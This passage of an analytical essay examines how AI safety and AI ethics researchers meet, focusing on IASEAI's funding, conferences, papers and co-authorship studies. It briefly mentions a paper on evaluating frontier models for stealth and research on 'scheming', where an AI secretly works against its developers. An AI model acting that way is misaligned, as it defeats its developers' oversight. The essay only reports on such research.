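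The name combines both communities' adjectives, which implies that an AI system should be both safe and ethical. Purdue University's *The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* gives the mission as ensuring that AI systems "operate safely and ethically, benefiting all of humanity". In more ambitious versions, the Future of Life Institute, which funds the association, writes that systems should be "guaranteed" to operate this way, and CDAC Network describes work on the technical foundations of "provably safe and ethical AI". The association also wants enforceable rules that go beyond industry self-regulation.

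A guarantee is easier to imagine for safety than for ethics. An engineer might prove, under stated assumptions, that a warehouse robot will always slow down near a person. To prove that a risk score is ethical, the engineer would first have to choose between calibration and equal error rates.

### Leaders and money

Surf Wiki's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, lists three board members: Russell, Mark Nitzberg (the interim executive director), and Amir Banifatemi. Nitzberg had worked with Russell at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, so two of the three came from the same safety institute.

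The 14 other members of the steering committee were more mixed. At least seven had taken part in earlier forums:

- Max Tegmark and Kate Crawford were at Asilomar.
- Eric Horvitz and Francesca Rossi sat on the Partnership on AI's first full board.
- Gillian Hadfield was a programme chair of AIES in 2019.
- Yoshua Bengio spoke at Minding the Gap.
- Alondra Nelson was a discussant at Stanford.

Bengio and Tegmark are known for their concern about catastrophic risk, and Crawford, Nelson and Rossi for work on ethics and social effects. The committee also included Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND and two members from Tsinghua University in Beijing.

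Ethics researchers also have a formal role in the association's Council, which develops its policies and advises on strategy for community, research, policy and education. Its Community Committee includes Rossi, Margaret Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies the social effects of data and AI. Helen McElhinney, the director of CDAC Network, also sits on the committee and chairs a working group on people's right to know when AI shapes decisions about them.

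IASEAI has more than 2,000 members, according to CDAC Network. Organisations can also become affiliates, as Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI did. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), an unsigned summary of a question session with Russell, lists 136 affiliates and gives Russell's title as "President pro tempore".

The Future of Life Institute has awarded IASEAI at least $3.8 million. The Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), published five days before the first conference, lists a grant of $1,850,000. A page of the same title from July 2026 lists another $1,950,000. Both grants were for general support, so the association could decide how to spend them. They are not evidence that the Institute influenced the choice of papers. But the Institute had also convened Asilomar, and its co-founder Tegmark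 was on IASEAI's steering committee, so a major donor from the safety community also had a voice in the association.

### Two days at the OECD

The first conference took place on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. ICT4Peace, which took part, said the audience came from universities, industry, government and civil society. CDAC Network says the event drew "thousands of participants", a figure that probably includes livestream viewers.

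The programme had more than 40 talks, with tracks on global coordination, safety engineering, disinformation, interpretability and alignment. Three of these five subjects are typical of safety research, and none is mainly about fairness or accountability. Tracks usually run at the same time, so an alignment researcher could probably have spent much of the conference among other alignment researchers.

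The Wikipedia article names ten notable participants. The table sorts them by the work they are best known for in debates about AI.

| Main concern | Participants |
|---|---|
| Safety of advanced AI | Yoshua Bengio, Anca Dragan, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark |
| Ethics and social effects | Kate Crawford, Margaret Mitchell, Maria Ressa |
| Economics and diplomacy | Joseph Stiglitz, Amandeep Singh Gill |

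This list favours famous people and is not a list of keynote speakers, so the five-to-three split is weak evidence about the other talks. Speakers also don't always talk about the subject they are known for. Hinton was a keynote speaker, according to *The path to safe, ethical AI*, an account by the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute. His keynote, "What Is Understanding?", was about how AI systems process meaning.

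Two speakers addressed problems that concerned both communities. Hadfield called for governments to develop the legal capacity to anticipate problems with AI. Evi Micha presented a way to align AI using "linear social choice", a branch of voting theory. It represents each possible chatbot answer as a set of numerical features and each person's preferences as weights on those features. The developer has to find one set of weights for everyone.

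Suppose a chatbot can give three answers. The first scores 3 for helpfulness and 0 for caution, the second scores 1 for each, and the third scores 0 for helpfulness and 3 for caution. One person cares only about helpfulness and another only about caution. Both rank the second answer second, which makes it a compromise. But no weighted sum of the two scores can rank it first if both weights are positive. With a weight of 1 on each score, it totals 2 and the other answers total 3. A safety researcher might see a technical limit on what the chatbot can learn, and an ethics researcher might ask who loses when the compromise is unavailable.

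### A call to governments

IASEAI ended its first conference with a ten-point call to action for lawmakers, researchers and civil society. The call recommended global cooperation, binding safety standards and more public money for research. Binding standards went further than the voluntary Asilomar principles. Ethics and safety researchers could both support such standards while disagreeing about what developers should have to test.

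IASEAI deliberately held its conference in Paris just before governments met there for the AI Action Summit. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's pledges, and US Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could "strangle" AI. Paul Salmon, a professor of human factors who had attended the IASEAI conference, complained that the government summit sidelined safety in favour of commercial interests.

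*IASEAI '25* (2025), a report by an attendee from the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a safety advocacy group in Washington, said the conference had "primarily convened those already committed to AI safety". CAIP wanted to bring in sceptics of regulation, and from that point of view Mitchell and Russell were on the same side. The comment is therefore better evidence that IASEAI attracted people who wanted regulation than that it attracted only one research community.

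### The papers of 2026

More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the second conference, a three-day meeting at UNESCO House in Paris, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. AAAI Press handled the accepted papers. The Proceedings of IASEAI Conference, dated 15 July 2026, contains 58 papers, including Roytburg and Miller's study of co-authorship between AI ethics and AI safety researchers.

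The papers are listed alphabetically by first author, an order that should have little connection with subject. The table covers the 25 from Li to Scher and groups them by subject based on their titles, using the same rule as for AIES but separating ethics from other subjects.

| | Papers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 10 (40%) | Safeguards weakened by further training; a treaty on superintelligence; tests for self-driving cars |
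| Both | 1 (4%) | Roytburg and Miller's study |
| Ethics | 9 (36%) | Biased content; privacy; companies' environmental claims; a measure of pluralism in AI |
| Other | 5 (20%) | Data centres outside the US; benchmarks for the public sector; foot complications in diabetic patients |

By this count, the two communities were almost equally represented. At AIES in 2025, 7% of titles concerned safety, alone or with ethics, compared with 44% here. The other 33 papers could change the balance, but even if none of them concerned safety, the share here would still be 19%.

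Safety research at IASEAI covered much besides superintelligence. One paper proposed a simulator for rare and difficult driving situations. Another used language models to judge how chatbots responded to people showing signs of psychosis, and checked those judgements against clinicians'. It counts as safety research because it tests for harmful output, but it could equally interest an ethics researcher concerned with vulnerable users. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* was closer to traditional safety concerns. Its authors included Viktoriya Krakovna and Allan Dafoe, who had worked on the subject since the early forums.

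The ethics papers also covered varied subjects, and only two of the 25 titles mentioned fairness or bias. There was more on privacy, law and mental health than on error rates in risk scores.

A conference can accept a balanced set of papers without getting authors from the two communities to talk to each other. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a session on AI, human values and social norms. Nathan Walker presented an index of AI and human rights, and two speakers from the Center for AI and Digital Policy discussed governance and democratic values. Zuzanna Wojciak of WITNESS, a human rights group, also spoke. This session, at least, grouped speakers who all approached values through rights or policy rather than alignment research.

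### Who works with whom

The best evidence about the people around IASEAI comes from *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which examines why research on AI's risks to people so seldom involves studying people. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 for the paper. Shalaleh Rismani, who had presented her hazard analysis at Stanford, was one of the six authors.

They recruited mainly from attendees of the 2026 conference, because it had a substantial technical safety community as well as researchers from other fields. They contacted people who had published at least one paper or held a senior position, then found others through social media and by searching for people who had written influential papers. Respondents placed themselves in four groups: 32 technical, 26 sociotechnical, 25 governance and 10 normative (philosophy and ethical theory). About 91% worked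 in North America or Europe, and only seven people worked in industry.

Each person rated how often they collaborated with each research area, from "never" to "always". Technical researchers reported significantly less collaboration than the sociotechnical and governance groups, which did not differ significantly. Bo and colleagues left the normative group out of the statistical comparison because it was so small.

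These groups do not correspond exactly to safety and ethics, because the division is partly between engineers and everyone else. "Technical" covered alignment and interpretability, but also model training and mathematical proofs, so an engineer working on fairness could have chosen it. Most empirical ethics research fell under "sociotechnical".

Different group sizes could also explain some of the gap. Suppose a field has 100 technical researchers and 25 social scientists, and 20 pairs collaborate, each with one person from each group. Then 80% of the social scientists have a partner from the other group, but only 20% of the technical researchers do, even if everyone is equally willing. A lower rate among technical researchers is therefore consistent with reluctance to collaborate but does not establish it.

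The gap could be wider or narrower outside the sample, because most respondents had chosen to attend a mixed conference. The sample may understate the gap, since technical researchers with no interest in other fields would probably have stayed away. But the conference might also have attracted social scientists who are unusually keen to work with engineers, which would make the gap wider in the sample than outside it. The survey does show that the difference remained among people who attended the same conference.

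### Similar fears, different evidence

Bo and colleagues also asked about four risks: programmers losing their skills, minority languages disappearing, biased decisions in courts and hospitals, and human extinction. For each, respondents rated the overall risk and the likelihood that the harm had already appeared. On a five-point scale, the likelihood rating averaged 3.07 for biased decisions and 1.26 for extinction.

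The research groups did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the risks were, though governance researchers tended to think the harms were closer. There was no sign of technical researchers caring only about extinction while sociotechnical researchers cared only about bias. However, a sample this small could miss modest differences, and people who thought one community's concerns were absurd would have been unlikely to attend.

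They differed more over what counts as useful evidence. The possible methods for biased decisions included mathematical fairness constraints and tests of whether a more transparent system would help a judge decide fairly. Those for extinction included examining a model's internal workings and interviewing teams that had seen powerful systems behave in worrying ways. Bo and colleagues compared how useful people thought human studies and other methods were.

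In their statistical model, sociotechnical researchers favoured human methods by 0.74 points for serious, current risks, and technical researchers by 0.42. For serious future risks, the advantage fell to 0.41 and 0.09 respectively. So technical researchers still saw value in studying people, but they rated both kinds of method almost equally for a risk like extinction.

Interviewees avoided studies of people for practical as well as intellectual reasons. One lost a major grant and could not run a study that would have cost $300,000. Another estimated that a computational paper cost less than $1,000. Survey respondents rated lack of time as the greatest obstacle, followed by lack of money and lack of participants. Some students' supervisors also discouraged the work. One student told Bo and colleagues about trying to fit socially important questions into a doctorate that still looked like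 ordinary AI research.

Bo and colleagues recommended that grants allow for the higher cost of human studies and that people from different fields jointly supervise students. They also warned against "human-washing", by which they meant adding human participants to make research look well grounded without studying them rigorously. A conference could encourage human-washing by requiring a human study in every paper.

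### "Money and presence"

Bo and colleagues report that experts appreciated conferences like IASEAI but felt that the community still leaned towards safety. One interviewee, a governance researcher with at least ten years' experience, said "the safety groups have money and presence". Another, a sociotechnical researcher, thought the opportunities to bridge the two fields were superficial and said that bridging "didn't quite work this year". Both worked at North American universities, and neither did mainly technical research.

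These two remarks come from 17 interviews, and the people who volunteered were probably already interested in human research. The comment about money is consistent with the Future of Life Institute's grants. The comment about presence fits the famous speakers of 2025 better than it fits the papers of 2026, but it could still be accurate, because a community can supply fewer than half the papers and have most of the influence at the conference.

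The second interviewee did not want the fields to "flatten their differences completely" and asked whether people could approach those differences in a structured way, which is close to what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mean by critical bridging. A normative researcher described a more basic difficulty, that people interested in human-centred AI often could not find the experts. The sociotechnical researcher thought social scientists should help solve this by approaching safety researchers instead of waiting for an invitation.

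## Why many of the forums leaned toward one community

At six of the nine forums, one community was much better represented than the other from the first meeting. Safety researchers outnumbered fairness researchers at Asilomar and at the workshops in Oxford and San Francisco. Ethics research dominated the first programmes of AIES, Minding the Gap and the Stanford workshop. The Partnership on AI, SoLaR and IASEAI had many people from both communities, though not in equal numbers.

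| Forum | Convener | Main funders | Mix at the start | Mix later | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI, from 2016 | Technology companies | The companies, later also foundations | More ethics groups than safety groups | Similar membership; no safety specialist on the board by about 2021 | Guidance for companies; AI Incident Database |
| Asilomar, 2017 | Future of Life Institute | Musk, Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and others | 27 people from existential-risk organisations, 1 fairness researcher | Met once; the next conference in the series was on AGI | 23 principles |
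| Oxford, 2017 | Future of Humanity Institute and CSER | Future of Life Institute, for part of the report | Half from safety institutes and groups close to them | Met once | Report on malicious use |
| AIES, from 2018 | AAAI and ACM | Companies, a university and two existential-risk groups | 8% of papers on safety | 7% in 2025 | Peer-reviewed papers |
| San Francisco, 2019 | Some of the report's authors | None named | Few fairness researchers among the authors, more at the workshop | Met once | Ten recommendations |
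| Minding the Gap, 2019 | Volunteer researchers | None named | Nearly all ethics | Met once | Panels, no report |
| SoLaR, 2023 to 2025 | Volunteers, about half from safety | None named | 28% of papers on safety, 20% on ethics | 32% and 16% | 156 short papers |
| Stanford, 2023 | Lazar's lab and two Stanford centres | The same | 1 of 13 speakers clearly from safety, more among discussants | Second workshop in 2024, mix unknown | Workshop report |
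| IASEAI, from 2024 | Committee led by Russell | Future of Life Institute | 5 safety and 3 ethics figures among ten well-known participants | 40% of sampled papers on safety, 36% on ethics | Proceedings; call to governments |

### Little sign of drift

Four of the forums lasted long enough to provide evidence from two dates, and none of them showed a clear shift in members or papers toward one community. The communities' shares at AIES and SoLaR changed by only a few percentage points, and the Partnership kept most of its 2017 nonprofit members from both communities. The evidence on IASEAI covers speakers in 2025 but papers in 2026, so the two years are hard to compare.

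The leadership of two forums shifted toward ethics. The Partnership's board lost its only director who worked mainly on safety, and AIES lost its existential-risk sponsors and the programme chair from CSER. However, safety organisations stayed in the Partnership, and AIES published about the same share of safety papers as before.

Any explanation therefore has to account mainly for how the forums began. Departures and quarrels can explain at most a small part of the pattern, because people can leave a forum only after it starts, and five of the six one-sided forums had already met before the two communities quarrelled over the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training. The other possible explanations are the convener's network, money, and the different evidence and publications that each community values.

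### The convener's network

Broadly, when conveners chose the guests, the guest list resembled their own circle, and the resemblance was weaker where anyone could submit a paper. All seven members of Asilomar's scientific committee had also served on the committee for the previous conference, and half of the people at the Oxford workshop came from safety institutes or groups close to them. At AIES, safety researchers reviewed papers and helped to run the first conference, but the open call brought in mostly ethics papers. About half of SoLaR's first organisers worked on safety, and a fifth of the papers they accepted were about ethics.

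The Partnership on AI fits this pattern less well, because its corporate founders admitted rights groups that criticised their products. The companies had a reason to look beyond their own contacts, since the Partnership was meant to win public trust and needed outsiders to do so.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) traces the safety community's network to people interested in existential risk, in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and in longtermism (the view that protecting the long-term future is a leading moral priority). These people became what the paper calls an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Four activities sustain it: career advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

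Ahmed and colleagues describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a club, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds web forums on the future of AI. The student takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the same forums in their free time. On a conference list, this person would appear as a company engineer and friends from the club might appear as academics or policy advisers, although they had all learned about AI risk in the same place. Counting the institutions at Asilomar or Oxford may therefore understate how closely the guests were connected.

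METR, the evaluator that now works inside AI companies, has such connections. According to Transformer, METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from funding and recruitment groups associated with effective altruism. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder had worked at OpenAI.

Ahmed and colleagues did not study the ethics community in depth, so they cannot show that safety researchers are the more closed group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that there is little comparable research on AI ethics. The guest list of Minding the Gap suggests that ethics researchers can also fill a programme with their own colleagues.

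### What safety researchers say about their network

Some safety researchers defend close ties as efficient. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a research team, told Transformer that with someone he already knew, "it's just so much easier". Vetting a stranger takes time, and many in the field think there is little time left before AI becomes dangerous.

Another explanation is that the AI safety community built its own institutions, partly because universities offered it few places. David Krueger, one of SoLaR's organisers, said most academics had until recently dismissed alignment as "very fringe". According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, the field had no degree courses or established credentials, so donors had to back people without the usual signs of competence and pay for new training programmes.

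People in AI safety have also called their own community insular. The safety organisation FAR.AI interviewed people in the field for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) and asked what mistakes the movement had made. The answers varied a great deal, but "being too insular" was among the most common.

The community may be less united than Ahmed and colleagues suggest. Campos and Schiff describe a split that opened around 2015. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute thought alignment was extremely difficult and expected AI to improve very suddenly. A newer group, including Dario Amodei, expected slower progress and wanted to work with the companies building AI. People in the field still argue over whether Open Philanthropy did harm by giving OpenAI $30 million. Critics say the grant sped up dangerous research, while defenders reply that OpenAI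 would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant may have bought some influence over its approach to safety.

This disagreement is real, but it is weak evidence against the network explanation. People who have argued with each other for ten years know each other and can invite each other, so a convener can hold a lively debate among safety researchers without including anyone who studies discrimination.

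### Money

If funding determines who attends, a forum's mix of ethics and safety researchers should reflect its donors' priorities and change when its donors change. Safety donors had enough money to shape forums. Open Philanthropy had given $330 million for work on AI risk by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff, and some of it paid for conferences and fellowships. The Musk Foundation was the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about $4.2 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

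Asilomar and Oxford fit the prediction because safety donors paid for Asilomar and partly funded the Oxford report. IASEAI fits only partly. It received funding from the Future of Life Institute, but safety and ethics papers were almost equally common in the 2026 sample. Stanford is a weak test because Stanford HAI lists only the organisers' own institutions as supporters, so the funders' influence can't be distinguished from the organisers'.

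AIES is the best test of whether sponsors' money brought in safety papers, because its sponsors changed while the societies behind it stayed the same for years. Two existential-risk groups helped fund the first two conferences but apparently not the one in 2025. If their funding had this effect, the share of safety papers should have fallen noticeably, but it barely changed.

In 2022, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes through the FTX Future Fund, which dissolved after his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that year. Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong" afterwards. Its survival suggests that the network outlasts individual donors, but the community still had other donors, above all Open Philanthropy, so this does not prove that it could do without money.

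Money probably matters more before a forum's invitations go out than after. Donors associated with effective altruism pay for much of the training of new alignment researchers. Applications to MATS, one such programme, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, which also reports that US federal agencies have limited interest in funding alignment research. A workshop organiser five years later will find many trained people to invite, even if no donor pays for the workshop. On this view, money widened the safety community's network and conveners then drew on it, so it is hard to separate the influence of money from that of networks.

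### Different evidence, different rewards

Researchers choose meetings partly by how useful it is to publish there. If this explains the imbalance, forums with formal publications should attract ethics researchers, who need such publications for academic careers, and forums with informal or quick publication should suit safety researchers better.

Safety researchers' comments support the idea. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish, and that three months at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding machine learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, did not know how to write that kind of paper, or were too busy.

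The two communities also use different methods, which makes it hard for them to review each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers often involve affected people in the research, while safety papers almost never do. Only safety papers trace the internal circuits of a language model. A reviewer from either community may not know how to judge the other's evidence, such as interviews with patients or a circuit diagram.

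Distrust makes this worse. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models at Harvard, told Transformer that academics had been as wary of alignment researchers as people are of strangers who want to convert them. Transformer also describes a paper warning that research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, could repeat the mistakes of ape language research 50 years ago, when a small group of committed researchers read too much into what the animals did.

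AIES and SoLaR fit the prediction. AIES has formal proceedings and few safety papers. SoLaR let authors publish the same work elsewhere, so ethics researchers lost nothing by presenting there and safety researchers did not have to wait. IASEAI does not fit, because it has formal proceedings but still attracts many safety papers. Safety researchers will evidently write for a peer-reviewed venue if people they respect run it and read it, so the value of a publication depends partly on who runs and reads the venue.

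### Members who left

If departures caused the imbalance, members of one community should have left at a higher rate. Only the Partnership on AI has published membership lists over a long enough period to check. Access Now resigned partly over facial recognition, and a few other rights groups are missing from the 2025 list, but most of the early nonprofits from both communities remain.

Departures seem to have changed the mix of ethics groups more than the balance between ethics and safety. Groups that campaign against a technology were more likely to leave, while groups that study it or advise companies on it mostly stayed.

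Researchers can drop out of a conference by no longer submitting papers, which leaves almost no record. Such departures might explain why safety papers remained rare at AIES while the safety field grew, though safety researchers may never have submitted in large numbers.

### The quarrel of 2023

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Early signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the 2021 critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell.

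The four replied three days later through the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru had founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish synthetic from real media, but accused the Future of Life Institute of "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds (DAIR, 2023). They called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignored the harm AI was already doing. The letter also carried false signatures for Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer, and the Future of Life Institute then began to verify new signatories.

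Campos and Schiff count two episodes among those that turned a disagreement over priorities into resentment. First, Google pushed Gebru out after a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models. Then, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, some ethics researchers asked why he had not protested on her behalf. Campos and Schiff also point out that Gebru had wanted to start her own "Slow AI" movement in 2022, so the two sides agreed to some extent on slowing AI development, though they fought over the reasons.

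At least one participant in the quarrel later took part in forums with people from the other side, which counts against the idea that the quarrel discouraged people from attending. Mitchell, a co-author of the reply, sat on SoLaR's 2024 panel with Bengio, who had signed the letter. In 2025 she took part in the first IASEAI conference, as did Max Tegmark, whose Institute had published the letter and was funding the association. She also joined an IASEAI committee. The Stanford workshop, held less than eight months after the letter, brought members of both communities together for two days.

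Mitchell is only one person, and she is well known. A junior researcher might fear that colleagues would disapprove of attending a conference funded by the other side. No forum publishes a list of the people who declined to come, so the number who stayed away for this reason is unknown. The quarrel may well have kept some people away from forums after 2023, but it cannot explain why so few fairness researchers were at Asilomar in 2017.

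### Who writes with whom

Two large studies of published papers show how separate the communities are outside these forums. Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, the share of collaborations that are between researchers in the same community.

Homophily is the share of co-authorship links that stay within one community. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal study safety, while Dee, Eli and Fay study ethics. Each pair of safety researchers has written a paper together, which makes three links. Dee has written with Eli, and Eli with Fay, which makes two more. Cal and Dee have written together, which makes the sixth. Five of the six links stay within one community, so homophily is 83%. If the researchers had chosen co-authors at random, it would be about 40%, because only 6 of the 15 possible pairs belong to the same community.

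Each community's own figure is lower than the overall figure. Four links involve a safety researcher, and three of them (75%) stay within safety. Three links involve an ethics researcher, and two of them (67%) stay within ethics. The paper by Cal and Dee counts as a link between communities in both of these figures, but only once in the overall figure.

Roytburg and Miller's results closely resemble this example. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 about safety or ethics. Homophily was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. Based on the number of possible pairs, random collaboration would have produced about 50% overall.

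They also looked for people who connect the two communities. In the example, every chain of co-authors from Ana to Fay passes through Cal and Dee. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers. In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller write that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of such connections, but their detailed results are for authors.

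The divide explains less of that concentration than it seems to. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. In any network with a few very prolific authors, most connections run through them, whatever they work on. The distances also show a weaker divide than the homophily does. A chain of five or fewer links connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% under random labels. But it connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, slightly less than the share for mixed pairs.

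The study's main weakness is how it labels papers. Roytburg and Miller counted a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if it matched keywords from only one list, and as mixed if it matched both. Their safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so a paper on testing a hiring tool for gender bias could count as mixed without discussing safety. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had mixed records. The three homophily figures are arithmetically consistent only if collaborations with these mixed-record authors are left out, as they seem to have been. In that case, the 83.1% covers only the less mixed half of the field and omits many of the people most likely to connect the two communities.

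Roytburg and Miller also excluded preprints, where much safety research appears, so their study leaves out collaborations that never reached a conference. It is unclear whether including them would raise or lower the result.

### What the papers discuss

Two researchers can write a paper together and still ignore each other's field, so the content of papers also matters. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to score papers from 1 to 4 on engagement with the other field and, separately, on how well they integrated its concerns. It scored 3,536 of the 3,555 papers in their study; they could not obtain the full text of the other 19. A safety paper that mentioned fairness research in passing would score 2 for engagement, and only scores of 3 and 4 counted as high. The two scores together placed each paper in one of the four modes.

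| Mode | Ethics papers | Safety papers | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | 24 (1.4%) | 48 (2.7%) | 72 |
| Critical bridging | 21 (1.2%) | 38 (2.1%) | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | 26 (1.5%) | 6 (0.3%) | 32 |

Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field. One argued that people who worry about losing control of AI assume a level of competence that deployed systems often lack. Safety papers were more likely both to bridge the fields and to mention ethical concerns without engaging with the arguments behind them.

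A paper could be labeled "disengagement" just because it kept to its subject. Someone who improves a method for measuring error rates in loan decisions, for example, may have no reason to mention superintelligence. The 95.4% figure is therefore good evidence that joint work is rare, but it does little to show hostility.

The classification is also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers, and their initial agreement with the model was only moderate, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found the reasons convincing, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. Some of that increase may reflect the model's influence on them. They checked only 100 of the papers that the model had first marked as disengaged. If the model was wrong about 2% of all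 the papers it marked that way, it missed about 67, more than the number it identified as bridging.

### What papers cannot show about meetings

Neither study measures what happens at a forum. Both use published papers, which show who worked together and what they wrote, but not who was invited, who felt unwelcome, or who changed their mind in conversation. The two studies include the full proceedings of only one of the nine forums, AIES. SoLaR published no formal proceedings, and the 2018 and 2020 reports were not conference papers.

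The studies cannot show which explanation is right either. Homophily would probably be high whether conveners invited their friends, the communities distrusted each other's evidence, or the two communities had quarrelled. Roytburg and Miller combine six years of papers in one figure, but separate figures for each year could show whether homophily rose after the pause letter. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that understanding the communities themselves would take fieldwork by sociologists and anthropologists.

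The figures help explain why conveners have difficulty drawing people from both fields. A safety researcher who invited only past co-authors would get few people from ethics, and the best-connected people in both fields are in demand elsewhere. A balanced guest list takes deliberate effort, or an open call that both communities read.

### The case for separate forums

A forum's lean toward one community matters only if the two communities gain from meeting, and there are good reasons to think they sometimes do not. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge the danger of forcing the two fields into a single approach. The danger is partly practical, because if everyone used the same tests for AI systems, everyone would miss the same faults.

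Mixed forums can also weaken their participants' demands. Asilomar's 90% rule favoured principles that hardly anyone opposed, and the Partnership on AI could not back a ban on facial recognition while its members included companies that sold it. Rights groups could demand the ban if they met alone, and safety researchers could likewise demand a halt to superintelligence development.

Campaigners may even achieve more by working separately. Campos and Schiff describe Henry Spira, an animal welfare activist who ran hostile advertisements against companies such as Revlon while negotiating with their staff. They also discuss the "radical flank effect", in which radical activists make companies more willing to deal with moderates. An ethics group that demands a ban could therefore help a safety group that asks for an audit. But researchers have found that radicals sometimes harm moderates instead,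 so it is risky to base a strategy on this effect.

Specialists also need time with other specialists. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making models robust against attack, while about 20% of the disengaged papers did. Researchers evidently do most of this work without drawing on the other field, and a general conversation about values would not help them much.

However, separation also causes problems. According to Transformer, language researchers complain that newcomers to the study of models' inner workings, who rarely take part in mainstream academic conferences, tend to rediscover existing methods. Roytburg and Miller argue that because of the separation, governments receive two incomplete accounts of the problem, one that neglects bias and another that neglects catastrophe.

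Separating the two communities does the most harm where one community's remedy causes the other's problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research showing that methods for reducing toxic output can bias a language model against marginalised groups. A safety team might test a toxicity filter and find that it blocks abuse well, while a fairness team might later find that it also blocks ordinary messages in a minority dialect. Even if the two teams held separate conferences on everything else, they would need to design that test together before the company releases the filter.
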